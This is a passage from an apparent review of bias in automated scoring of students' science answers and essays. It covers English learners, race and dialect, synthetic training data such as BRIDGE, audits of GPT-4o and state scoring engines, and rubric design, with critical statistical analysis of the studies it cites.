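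Siedahmed and colleagues see this as a sign that prompts can reduce bias. But the second prompt also had an easier rubric, which dropped the requirement of "complete explanation or justification" for a 4. That change alone could have raised the scores of both sets of answers.

The newest models in these studies of students' answers belong to the GPT-5 generation, so it is unknown whether the leading models of late 2026 still mark down weakly written science. More recent work on a different task suggests that researchers should also test other aspects of wording, such as how confident an answer sounds. In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), language models reviewed research papers that had been rewritten in different styles. They gave native and non-native versions nearly identical scores but consistently scored confident versions higher than hesitant ones. If models score students' answers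 the same way, a student who writes "maybe the sound goes through the glass" could score lower than a classmate who states the same idea as a fact.

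## Too few strong answers from English learners in the training data

A trained scorer is more likely to recognise good science in unfamiliar wording if its training data include good answers worded that way. English learners write few such answers on the California Science Test. Wang and colleagues report that on a typical question only 3.76% of English learners' answers earn the top score. Since English learners write about 14% of all answers, their top-scoring answers make up less than 1% of the total. Most other students don't get high results either. In 2024–25, 32.7% of all students reached the top two of the test's four levels, according to the California Department of Education.

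Suppose a developer collects 3,000 scored answers to one question, as Texas did. At California's proportions, about 430 would come from English learners, and about 16 of those would have the top score.

### How training on average error treats a small group

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the human scores, averaged over all the training answers. This is known as empirical risk minimisation. With two groups of students, the average splits into two parts:

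average loss = (n₁ / n) × average loss for English learners + (n₂ / n) × average loss for other students

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers from the two groups, and n is the total. Each training step adjusts the model to lower this average, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size.

In the invented set of 1,000 answers from the fairness audit, English learners wrote six of the top answers and other students wrote 255. If an adjustment to the model lowered the loss on each of the six by 1 and raised the loss on each of the 255 by 0.03, the combined loss would fall by 6 for the English learners' answers and rise by 7.65 for the others. Training would therefore not make the adjustment, even though it would correct the six English learners' scores and leave most of the other students' scores unchanged.

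A small weight does no harm if both groups' strong answers look alike, because the model can then learn from the 255 how to credit the six. It becomes a problem when English learners express good science in wording that other students' strong answers rarely contain. A flexible model can learn to credit both kinds of wording if it has enough examples, but six may not be enough. The number of strong answers from English learners should therefore matter as well as their share of the total.

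Models can also miss ideas that are rare in their training data. Djagba, Haudek and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models*, studied 1,466 high-school answers about two negatively charged carts that push each other apart. Only 19 answers correctly linked energy with electrical force. Their baseline model was 98.3% accurate at deciding whether an answer made this link, yet it found none of the test answers that did. The study did not compare language groups, but a model could miss a rare way of writing just as easily as a rare idea.

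### Four training mixes on the California test

Guo and colleagues tested whether the mix of students in the training data affects English learners' scores. For each of 21 eighth-grade questions, they fine-tuned BERT on four sets of answers. One set came only from English learners and one only from other students. A third had the natural mix, about 15% from English learners, and the fourth had equal numbers from both groups. Each question had about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 answers from English learners.

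To compare the mixes fairly, the researchers cut all four sets to the number of answers available from English learners. If a question had 1,000 answers from English learners, its natural mix therefore had roughly 1,000 answers, only about 150 of them from English learners.

Guo and colleagues found no bias in accuracy and no distortion of the score gap on questions with about 1,000 or more answers from English learners, but concluded that there could be a problem at about 200. The finding for large datasets is reassuring because the gap was almost identical in human and machine scores. However, several features of the study make the 1,000-answer threshold doubtful.

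One is that they measured accuracy on a test set that mixed both groups and did not report it for English learners alone. If a model became 5 percentage points less accurate on English learners' answers and stayed the same on everyone else's, accuracy on a natural mix, with 15% of answers from English learners, would drop by only 0.75 points. "No bias" here means that changing the training mix did not noticeably change overall accuracy.

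The middle-sized group also had only five questions, too few for the statistical test that Guo and colleagues used on the score gaps. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether differences between paired numbers, here the human and machine gaps on each question, lean consistently in one direction. Its most extreme result comes when every difference has the same sign. For n questions, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is:

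smallest p = 2 / 2ⁿ

With five questions, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the machine had widened the gap on all five. The lack of a significant distortion at about 1,000 answers is therefore almost no evidence of safety.

The study's abstract and methods section disagree on how many questions had each sample size. The abstract, which Guo and colleagues kept unchanged in the published version, lists ten questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, five with 1,000 and six with 200. The methods section lists six with 30,000 and ten with 200. The methods section is probably right, because the study reports p-values of 0.002 for the smallest size, which the test can produce with ten questions but not with six.

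Guo and colleagues count any departure from the gap in human scores as "distortion", whether the machine's gap is wider or narrower. On the small questions, the equal mix counts as distorting because it made the gap narrower than the human one. Whether that made the scores less fair depends on whether the human scores were fair, which the data can't show.

Cutting the sets to equal size made questions with few answers from English learners harder for the machine to score than they would be in practice. A question with 200 answers from English learners would normally also have over 1,000 from other students, and a developer would train on all of them. Guo and colleagues' models had about 200 answers in all, so some of the trouble at this size may come from a shortage of answers of every kind.

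### Amplification when data are scarce

Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Guo's, came closer to a developer's real situation. They chose five questions from the same test, each with about 200,000 answers, and set aside 15% of the answers for testing. They then trained BERT on 1% of the training answers, or about 1,400 per question, including about 200 from English learners. Judging by the totals they report, roughly 5 to 26 of those 200 would have earned the top score. Because the test sets remained large, the researchers could measure the results for strong English learners far more precisely than developers usually can.

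On all five questions, machine scoring widened the gap between the groups' top-score rates. Bias amplification averaged 1.19 percentage points over ten training runs per question, an increase of 3.4% to 9.0% over the gap in the human scores. The gap in average scores also grew on every question, by 0.003 to 0.028 points on the 0-to-2 scale. These increases are small compared with the gap in human scores, which was about half a point on Guo and colleagues' largest questions.

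The results still weaken the claim that 1,000 answers from English learners are enough. Guo and colleagues' natural mix at that size had about as many answers in total as Wang and colleagues' training sets, and slightly fewer from English learners. By repeating their runs, Wang and colleagues detected a widening gap that a single comparison of five questions could not have established.

They did not report amplification for the same questions with the full training data, so they can't show how much of the amplification was due to scarcity. The near-identical gaps in Guo and colleagues' largest datasets suggest that more data would eliminate most of it.

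### Borrowing content from one student and style from another

Wang and colleagues devised BRIDGE (Bias-Reducing Inter-group Data GEneration) to make up for the shortage of strong answers from English learners. It combines strong answers from other students with weaker answers from English learners, both of which are plentiful.

Take the question about mouse fur, with invented answers. A fluent student writes, "The tan mouse is most fit because its fur blends in with the sand, so predators don't notice it." An English learner writes, "The black mouse he die fast because is hot in the beach." The method has three steps:

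1. GPT-4o rewrites the science of the strong answer in the style of the English learner's answer. It might produce, "The tan mouse he is most fit because is same color of the sand and predators no see him."
2. A second model, trained on real and generated answers, estimates the probability that a student wrote the new answer. BRIDGE keeps it only if this probability is above 0.6, which removes many answers that are too polished.
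3. The new answer joins the training set, labelled as an English learner's answer with the top score.

Wang and colleagues added 20 such answers for each question. They compared this with three other ways of adding 20 top-scoring answers from English learners: real answers from the unused data, copies of those already in the training set (oversampling), and GPT-4o paraphrases of them. The table gives bias amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

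| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE cut the average by 44%, compared with 24% for real answers. Overall accuracy barely changed, but with so few strong answers from English learners, it could hardly have changed much.

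Training on an answer five times multiplies its weight in the average loss by five, so copying corrects the imbalance that empirical risk minimisation creates. If low weight were the whole problem, copies should have helped about as much as new answers. They barely changed the average, which suggests that the models mainly lacked variety. Paraphrases add some variety, but light ones are close to copies, and heavy ones may lose the scientific content or the learner's style.

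On question 4, adding answers did not reduce amplification. It was slightly higher with BRIDGE (1.70) or real answers than with no additions (1.56), but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The original model also scored this question least accurately, so perhaps 20 more answers of any kind were too few. Wang and colleagues found the improvement from BRIDGE statistically significant on questions with larger initial bias, such as 1 and 5, but inconclusive on question 3.

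The filter mattered most on question 3, where BRIDGE reduced amplification from 0.73 to 0.31 points with the filter but only to 0.71 without it. Spot-checks also suggested that fewer of the generated answers were good without the filter.

Surprisingly, the imitations did better than real answers on three questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because BRIDGE pairs typical top-score content with learners' language, which gives the model a more concentrated training signal. A less welcome possibility is that twenty answers in learners' style, all with the top score, teach the model to give more points for the style itself. The model would then raise the scores of English learners' weak answers along with their strong ones, which would also reduce bias amplification.

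Wang and colleagues infer from the result on question 1 that the model no longer scores strong English learners too low. That doesn't follow, because bias amplification combines top answers scored too low with top scores given to weaker answers, and they don't report the two separately. The share of strong English learners whose answers the model scored too low, before and after BRIDGE, would measure this directly, and it could be calculated from their large test sets.

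### Whether content and style come apart

BRIDGE assumes that an answer's content determines its score and that its style reveals the student's group. As evidence, Wang and colleagues compared answers with the same human score. A simple classifier could still tell English learners' answers from other students' using BERT's embeddings. Given one answer of each kind, it would pick out the English learner's about 79% to 83% of the time. They argue that this difference must be style, since answers with equal scores should have equal content.

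Answers with the same score of 0, 1 or 2 can still differ in content. English learners score lower on average, so more of their 1-point answers may have only just earned the point. This difference would not average out in a large sample, because it runs in one direction. The groups may also attend different schools and learn different examples. The classifier therefore shows that the groups' answers differ, but not that they differ only in style.

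In a scientific explanation, some of the wording is part of the content. "The mouse is tan and the sand is tan and it lives long" contains the right facts, but it doesn't state that the colour causes the long life. A rewrite that replaces "because" with "and" to sound more like an English learner may remove the reasoning that earned the point. Wang and colleagues accept that content and style may not be separable when expression is part of what a test measures. On a science test, a missing causal link is not as easy to separate from the content as a missing verb ending.

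BRIDGE may also copy the wrong style. It imitates English learners in general, most of whom did not earn the top score. Students who can write a full explanation in English may be close to leaving the English learner category, and may write quite differently from classmates who have just arrived. If so, few strong English learners write like the invented answer about the mouse ("he is most fit"), and it does little to help them. Experts could check this by comparing the generated answers with the thousands of real strong ones in Wang and colleagues' data.

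### Training on imitations of students' writing

Every generated answer also needs a correct score. BRIDGE automatically assigns the top score, on the assumption that the rewriting preserved the scientific content, and its filter checks only whether the answer looks real.

*Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026) describes an experiment at Pearson, a testing company, that shows why this is not enough. A language model imitated each of 96 essays by ninth-graders in three ways, and expert raters scored the essays and judged which were real. One method showed the model real essays alongside failed imitations, and raters judged 82% of its imitations to be real. Yet when the original essay had earned the top score of 4, raters gave the imitation a 4 only 29% of the time, compared with 92% for the real essays. Another method rewrote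 essays sentence by sentence and preserved their average scores almost exactly, but raters recognised 74% of these as simulated.

A third method did reasonably well on both counts. It had the model take notes on one student's essay to predict another's. Raters mistook 75% of the resulting essays for real ones, and the raters' scores matched the original scores as often as they did for real essays. So convincing imitations with reliable scores are possible, at least for essays from a state where about 90% of students are White. Wolfe and Barber warn that some methods might over-represent the majority's language and bias scores against minority writers, but they did not test this.

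Generated imitations of students' answers tend to have too few errors. Djagba and colleagues gave GPT two students' answers about the carts, one of which contained the misspellings "reple" and "konetic". The three generated answers they print have no spelling mistakes. Adding more answers like these could worsen the imbalance for a model that already trains mostly on fluent writing.

Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, tried to correct this by training a language model on learners' essays with every error tagged. The generated essays still generally had fewer errors than real ones, especially at lower proficiency levels. Nguyen then trained BERT scorers entirely on real or entirely on generated essays. On 2,000 essays by English learners from one collection, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.70 with real essays, 0.60 with ordinary generated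 essays and 0.61 with those from the error-trained model. On another collection, the gap was much smaller, with 0.83 for real essays and 0.82 for those from the error-trained model. Replacing every real essay is a harsher test than adding 20 answers, and these essays test English, so errors legitimately affect the scores. But researchers evidently cannot assume that generated essays will work as well as learners' own writing.

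Some reported gains from generated answers come partly from how researchers test them. Djagba and colleagues report that, with one method of generating text, their model found 99.88% of the answers containing a rare idea about energy. Only 57 of the 1,466 real answers contained it, and missing even one would lower the result to 98.2%. The test must therefore have included hundreds of generated answers, which a model trained on similar ones will easily classify. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on real students' answers.

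Developers could instead pay for more human scoring. To find 20 more top answers on a typical California question, scorers would have to read about 530 answers from English learners. The cost would be real but modest for a state that hires thousands of scorers, and the work would also provide trustworthy scores for hundreds of weaker answers. Prompted language models do not need scored answers for each question, but they do not solve the problem either. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that both prompted models and a traditional scorer differed from human scorers on English learners' essays. The gaps were larger overall for the traditional scorer and subtler for the prompted models.

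### Synthetic essays by race

Researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, have tried a similar remedy for race. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) used a public collection of essays by students in grades 6 to 12. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at a time, all with the same score and by students of one racial group. The models had to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style.

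The guesses were right for only about a third of the resulting essays. GPT-4 tended to guess Asian and GPT-4o tended to guess White, regardless of who had written the examples. Badola and colleagues then trained scorers with generated essays for every group except White students. They kept the essays that followed a correct guess separate from those that followed a wrong one. The table gives the standardized mean difference for each group, where a positive number means the machine gave higher scores than people did.

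| Essays added | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

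Badola and colleagues conclude that the added essays can reduce bias even when the model guesses a student's race wrongly. Their results show only that the added essays reduced overscoring for every group. The original scorer had overscored all groups by similar amounts, and overscoring fell even for white students, for whom the researchers had added no essays. The differences between groups, which are what matter for racial fairness, were small to begin with and did not shrink. The researchers also chose the best version of each scorer using the same 2,000 essays on which they report the results, which tends to make every version look better than it is.

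*Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, used separate test essays. It added generated essays at every score level to the training data for seven essay questions, without asking for the style of any particular group. Scoring models trained only on students' essays tended to score Asian and Pacific Islander students too high. On a question about driverless cars, the excess was more than 0.2 standard deviations, and adding the generated essays reduced it to about 0.1. Each test set contained only 15 to 43 of these students, so the estimates are rough.

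In this case the machine's errors favoured the smallest group. When a model has few examples from a group, its errors on that group's work are harder to predict, but they don't necessarily lower the group's scores. Zhang and colleagues also got their improvement without imitating any group, so it may have come simply from having more essays at the rare score levels.

The essays that Zhang and colleagues generated with GPT-4 were much like students' essays on measures such as sentence variety, but machine scorers trained on real essays did worse on them. Scorers trained on the full training set of student essays reached kappas of at least 0.76 on real essays, but only 0.29 to 0.69 when their scores for GPT-4's essays were compared with the level it had been told to write at. Either the generated essays differed from students' writing in ways the measures missed, or many did not deserve their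 assigned scores. Zhang and colleagues want writing experts to grade a sample to find out.

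## What audits by race and dialect have found

No published research study appears to compare machine and human scores on science answers by students' race. Guo and colleagues grouped California's students by language, and the team that trained a network to score drawings of red dye had no demographic information. *AI and Machine Learning for Next Generation Science Assessments* (2024), a review of the field, names students' grade level and English learner status as particular concerns. State testing programmes run their own checks, but most of the public evidence on race comes from essays.

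### Official checks on science tests

A machine scored the answers to all 25 written questions on California's 2024–25 science test, according to the California Department of Education's *California Science Test 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026). ETS, which runs the scoring, uses older, feature-based models trained to score answers. Human scorers also marked a random sample of about 1,800 answers to each question. Across the questions, quadratic weighted kappa between human and machine scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, and the average machine score was always within 0.10 standard deviations of the human average.

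ETS also compares the averages within each student group. It treats a difference above the usual limit of 0.10 as a reason to investigate, not as an automatic failure.

This check is weak for small groups. About 5% of the eighth-graders who took the test were Black, so a random sample of 1,800 answers would include about 90 from Black students. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.85, the margin of error for 90 students is about 0.11 standard deviations. Chance alone could therefore make a fair machine exceed the threshold, or hide a real difference of the same size. The sample would include only about seven American Indian or Alaska Native students.

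California also checks for differential item functioning by comparing how different groups of students with similar total scores do on each question. In 2024–25 this analysis flagged one fifth-grade question and one eighth-grade question, and the California Department of Education reports that neither was biased. The result is mildly reassuring about machine scoring. Most questions on the test don't require writing, so if machine scoring greatly lowered one group's scores on a written question, that group should do worse on it than other students with similar totals. The analysis could still miss a smaller penalty, or one that affected only some students in the group.

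Texas, too, compares its engine with human scorers for each student group. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes this comparison for reading and writing tests, and the agency covers science in a separate report. The comparison uses a random sample of about a tenth of the answers. Random selection matters because Texas also sends human scorers the answers on which the engine is least confident, and including those in the audit would exaggerate the engine's errors.

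### Essay scoring before chatbots

Early audits found small differences between machine and hand scores, often in favour of the groups that critics worried about. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) reports that machine scoring of college students' open-ended work very slightly narrowed the gaps between racial groups. The gaps were large with either method. White and Asian students together averaged about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than other students.

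Other systems scored Asian students too high. ETS's e-rater, an older essay scorer, tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to a 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human scorers could easily see were off topic. On a reading comprehension test, a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 coding competition also gave Asian Americans higher scores than human scorers did.

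*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) compares nine scoring methods on more than 25,000 essays, using the measures that Loukina and colleagues had applied to spoken English. Four of the nine methods had average errors that differed significantly by race on at least one of the first three essay questions. Race explained at most 7.7% of the variation in a method's errors, and the largest figures all came from SKIPFLOW, a neural network. The two methods based on BERT showed no significant difference.

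When the researchers compared essays with the same human score, the racial differences on these three questions were no longer significant for any method. The overall differences may therefore have come from the mix of high and low scores in each group, as they did with Loukina and colleagues' artificial scorers.

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes feature-based scorers, neural networks, and hybrids of the two that aim to be both accurate and easy to explain. If a scorer counted references to the source text, for instance, an auditor could check whether it was missing one group's references.

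### GPT-4o and 13,121 essays

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang at ETS conducted the best-known audit of how a prompted language model scores students of different races. They gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12 and the rubric that expert human scorers had used, but no scored examples or information about students' race. The Hechinger Report described a June 2024 draft of the study.

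GPT-4o gave lower scores than human scorers did, averaging 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 3.7 for the human scorers. Its scores for White, Black and Hispanic students were each about 0.9 points lower on average. For Asian American students, the average was about 1.1 points lower, at 3.2 instead of 4.3, though it was still the highest of any group.

Most of this loss is general harshness, which affects everyone. The part specific to one group is the difference between its loss and other students' losses:

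extra penalty = group's average loss − other students' average loss

For Asian Americans, the extra penalty is roughly 1.1 − 0.9, or 0.2 points. The article gives a quarter of a point, based on less rounded figures. Johnson and Zhang wrote that the extra penalty was not terribly large but was too large to ignore. They found no comparable extra penalty for Black or Hispanic students.

The researchers don't know why Asian Americans lost more points. One possible cause is that GPT-4o gave few high scores. Human scorers gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. Suppose a machine takes an average of 0.5 points off essays that deserve a 3 and 1.5 points off essays that deserve a 5, whoever wrote them. A group with equal numbers of each would lose 1.0 point on average. A group in which three-quarters of the essays deserved a 5 would lose 1.25, even though the machine scores equally good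 essays alike.

Comparing essays with the same human score would help test this explanation. If the extra penalty disappeared, developers could fix much of the problem by stretching the machine's scores to match the human scale. If it remained, they would need to look for features of the essays that the model scored differently from the human scorers. Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct the general harshness but leave the extra penalty in place.

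A machine that scores all students equally harshly can still affect groups unequally when there is a pass mark. Suppose students need a 3 to pass and the machine lowers every score by one point. If 20% of one group and 40% of another deserve exactly a 3, the machine will fail an extra 20% of the first group and an extra 40% of the second.

The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* also found that ChatGPT's scores clustered, in this case near the average. It calls demographic bias minimal but notes that ChatGPT gave Black students lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students. A score gap is not by itself evidence of bias.

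The direction of racial bias varied between scoring systems. GPT-4o scored Asian American students too low, whereas the trained scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested without generated essays tended to score Asian and Pacific Islander students too high. Both studies used essays from the same public collection, but on different questions. An audit of one system therefore doesn't reliably predict the biases of another, and GPT-4o is an old model as of late 2026.

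### The same answer with a different stated race

Experiments can separate the effect of a student's race on scores from the effect of the writing, which is hard to do in an audit of real students' work. One design keeps the answer fixed and changes what the prompt says about its author, for example from "This student is White" to "This student is Black". If the scores differ over many answers and repeated runs, the label must be the cause.

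*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes how Melissa Warr and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 score the same writing samples paired with different descriptions of the student, such as Black or White, lower-class or upper-class, and public school or elite private school. The scores varied with the descriptions and tended to be lower when these mentioned low incomes or underperforming public schools. A prompt that leaves out race can therefore still introduce bias through details about a student's circumstances.

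Hardy gave ChatGPT a third-grader's essay twice, changing only the word "White" to "Black". The student described as White got a higher score and different feedback. This is a useful demonstration, but one essay can't show how often such differences occur or how large they are on average.

More recent results are less one-sided. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented in March 2026, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 on personal writing by 652 adolescents. The models scored each student's writing out of 100, with and without demographic details. Adding the details raised scores by an average of 1.73 points for White students, 1.75 for Hispanic students and 2.16 for students of mixed race. Changes for Black and Asian students were not statistically significant.

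The researchers suggest that newer models may be inflating the scores of marginalised students to appear fair. The racial results don't support that well, since White students gained almost exactly as much as Hispanic students. The demographic details also covered much more than race, so the experiment can't show which detail changed the scores. The researchers made up some of these details, such as religion, because they had no data on them.

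Adding a rubric to the prompt didn't solve the problem. The rubric alone lowered scores by 3.04 points. With both the rubric and the demographic details, scores were 0.50 points higher than with neither, a difference that was not quite significant. Adding the details to a prompt that already contained a rubric therefore raised scores by about 3.5 points. The two effects would be easy to miss because they nearly cancelled out on average.

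Stating a student's race in the prompt can also change a model's feedback, which an audit of scores would not detect. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* describes an experiment with four language models and 600 middle-school essays. The models gave more praise to students described as Black and put more emphasis on correcting the English of students described as Hispanic. If a science teacher used feedback like this, two students with the same wrong idea about sound might get different amounts of help with it.

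### The same answer in a different dialect

The other design leaves the author's race unstated and changes the dialect. An experimenter might have a machine score the red-dye answer "When the water hot, the water and dye particles be moving faster" and then a standard English version of it. Any consistent difference between the two scores is a penalty or a bonus for dialect.

Researchers who rewrite answers in African American English have to follow the dialect's grammar. In African American English, "be moving" describes something that happens regularly, so it suits a general statement about hot water but not a description of what one particle is doing now. A researcher who adds "be" to an answer without knowing this rule will produce sentences that no speaker would write, and may then measure how the machine scores those errors instead of how it scores the dialect.

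According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most tests for dialect bias create their examples by converting standard English into African American English with fixed rules or a language model, which tends to understate the effects of real dialect. The researchers instead started with real African American English and wrote matching standard versions. After a tweet that included "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". When models labelled the sentiment of both versions of a text, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs.

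A model that favours standard English could still give full marks to a correct answer in dialect. But a change of label when a text is put into dialect shows that dialect can alter how a model interprets the text. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that when models were asked questions in both varieties, their explanations tended to be at college reading level for standard English questions, but were more often at twelfth-grade level or below for African American English ones.

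*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it processes text, reduced the bias. Developers of scoring systems could try this method if they have access to those numbers, but they would have to check that the adjustment didn't also change how the model judged the science.

There is much less evidence on grading itself, and no published experiment appears to have measured how machines score science explanations rewritten in African American English. Siedahmed and colleagues came close when they changed a dialect feature in real students' maths answers to standard English. Jadhav and colleagues found penalties for informal and non-native English, mainly in essays, but did not test African American English.

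They attribute the penalties to models learning mostly from formal text and coming to associate informality with poor quality. They can't confirm this because they didn't examine the models' training data. They also started only with good answers, whose content deserved 7 to 10 points out of 10, and both models gave most maths answers nearly full marks. The experiment therefore can't show how the models treat half-right answers, which leave a grader more room for doubt.

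### Why a model may ignore race but penalise dialect

A model that gives an answer the same score whether its author is labeled "Black" or "White" may still mark down African American English. The model does not need the label to grade the answer, so developers can train it to disregard such labels, and an experimenter can remove them. But the model has to process dialect to find the science, because dialect is part of the wording. Training a model to be careful when race comes up may have no effect on how it scores the answer about hot water, which does not mention race.

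Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Hardy, found this kind of split outside grading. Language models described Black people fairly favourably when asked about them directly, but associated text in African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Hardy had earlier found racial bias in models' ratings of classroom teaching, even when the models weren't told the teacher's race.

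Removing names and demographic details is therefore a sensible precaution, but it solves only part of the problem. According to *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a growing body of research shows that language models can infer students' identities from their essays. A model can also treat a dialect unfairly without inferring race, by giving less credit to wording that is common in that dialect.

Conversely, a model might raise or lower scores when a prompt names the student's race but handle dialect well when there is no label. An experiment that states the student's race measures only the model's reaction to that label.

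An audit that compares average scores by race can also miss a dialect penalty, because many Black students don't write in African American English. Suppose a fifth of Black students' answers to a two-point science question contain features of the dialect, and a machine takes an average of 0.3 points off those answers, a serious penalty for the students affected. The average for all Black students would fall by only 0.06 points. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, that is about 0.09 standard deviations, just under the threshold at which California investigates.

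### How far the essay results apply to science

The ETS result is a poor basis for predicting the size of racial differences in science scores. Essay scorers are supposed to judge organisation and command of language as well as ideas, so a model and a human scorer can disagree about an essay for many reasons that don't apply to a 35-word explanation of camouflage. Short answers also contain fewer dialect features, and some contain none.

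On a science test, though, a penalty for dialect is harder to defend, because grammar is not supposed to count. The results for maths and programming suggest that style affects models less when they can check an answer against a definite solution. The Hamburg physics results suggest that models may still miss correct science when the writing is vague. Neither result shows that models penalise African American English, which can express a scientific idea as precisely as standard English.

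Scoring all students too harshly is mainly a risk with prompted language models. Training on human scores usually keeps a scorer's overall average close to the human average, as in California, whereas GPT-4o had only a rubric as a guide to how strict to be. A school that prompts a chatbot to grade science should first compare its average with a teacher's on the same answers. That comparison would quickly reveal general harshness, but finding a penalty for one group or dialect would require a separate check on equally good answers.

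The experiments that stated the student's race apply most directly to classroom chatbots. A state scoring engine receives the answer without a description of the student, but a teacher might type "He's from a low-income family and is still learning English" to get more suitable feedback. If the teacher then asks the chatbot to score the answer in the same conversation, those details could affect the score.

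## Changing rubrics and tasks so that more ways of explaining earn credit

Before training a model, developers can rewrite the rubric or the task so that more ways of explaining earn credit. A common change is to split one overall judgement into several smaller ones, such as whether an answer makes a claim, gives evidence and connects the two. Judging these separately makes a scorer less likely to rely on a general impression of how well the student writes.

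### Splitting the rubric for scientific arguments

The main test of this idea with English learners comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. *Computerized Text Analysis* (Lee, McNamara and colleagues, 2019) described a plan to collect arguments written in English by about 1,000 middle-school students, roughly 15% of them English learners. The researchers would compare how severely people and machines scored the English learners. They also planned to train models on scores from more biased and less biased people to see how much of a scorer's bias a machine copies.

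*Using automated analysis to assess middle school students' competence with scientific argumentation* (Wilson, Haudek and colleagues, 2024) reported results from 933 students. The researchers included Cheuk, whose essay had asked whether AI can be racist. *Validation of automated scoring for learning progression-aligned Next Generation Science Standards performance assessments* (Kaldaras and Haudek, 2022) explains how the scoring worked. People marked each element of an argument as present or absent, and fixed rules turned these marks into a total score. The team then trained an analytic model to mark each element, and used the same rules to turn its marks into a total. They also trained a holistic model to predict the total directly.

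Wilson and colleagues found that the analytic machine agreed better with people but was biased on some questions when it scored English learners. Overall agreement can improve despite this bias because most answers come from other students. *NLP‐enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* (Kim, Passonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the analytic machine was even harsher on English learners than the human scorers were, but gives no figure for the difference. A companion analysis from 2023, which used a Rasch model to compare severity, found no significant bias overall, though one machine model could widen the gap on certain questions.

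Wilson and colleagues also found slightly weaker performance on harder questions, which they put down largely to complex language and a shortage of high-level answers in the training data. Splitting a rubric doesn't add training answers, so if only a handful of English learners criticised an opposing argument, the model for that element had only those few answers to learn from. This may be why the machine's analytic scoring was harsher on some questions, but that is a guess.

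### How errors on parts reach the total

Suppose an answer must contain k elements to earn full marks, and the machine has a chance m of missing each one that is there. If its errors are independent, a complete answer gets full marks with this probability:

chance of full marks = (1 − m)ᵏ

If a scoring model has a 5% chance of missing each of three elements, a complete answer has an 85.7% chance of full marks. If the chance of a miss is 10% for English learners, their chance of full marks is 72.9%. A gap of 5 percentage points on each element becomes a gap of almost 13 points on the result. The errors add up less if they tend to fall on the same answers, as when one unfamiliar phrase causes the model to miss all three elements.

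Rubrics that accept alternatives have the opposite effect. If either of two reasons earns the point, a student who gives both loses it only if the machine misses both. The chance of that is 0.25% with a 5% miss rate and 1% with a 10% miss rate, so a difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.75. But a student who writes only one short reason doesn't get this protection.

Kaldaras and Haudek found both effects in the Bay Area data. They compared the two machines' scores with human scores on 19 questions and found consistent scoring on 15. One of the other four asked students to judge two arguments about sugar that had disappeared in water. Laura thinks some of it evaporated, while Mary thinks it broke into pieces too small to see. Students score from 0 to 3 depending on whether they say whose argument is stronger, give a reason and criticise the other argument.

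When the analytic machine misjudged at least one element of an answer, the total was still right 73% of the time if the answer deserved a 0, but too low 67% of the time if it deserved a 3. Errors on elements therefore did the most harm to the best answers, and most of those errors concerned the reasoning or the criticism. The holistic machine predicted only the total, so every error it made changed the total. Kaldaras and Haudek did not compare language groups.

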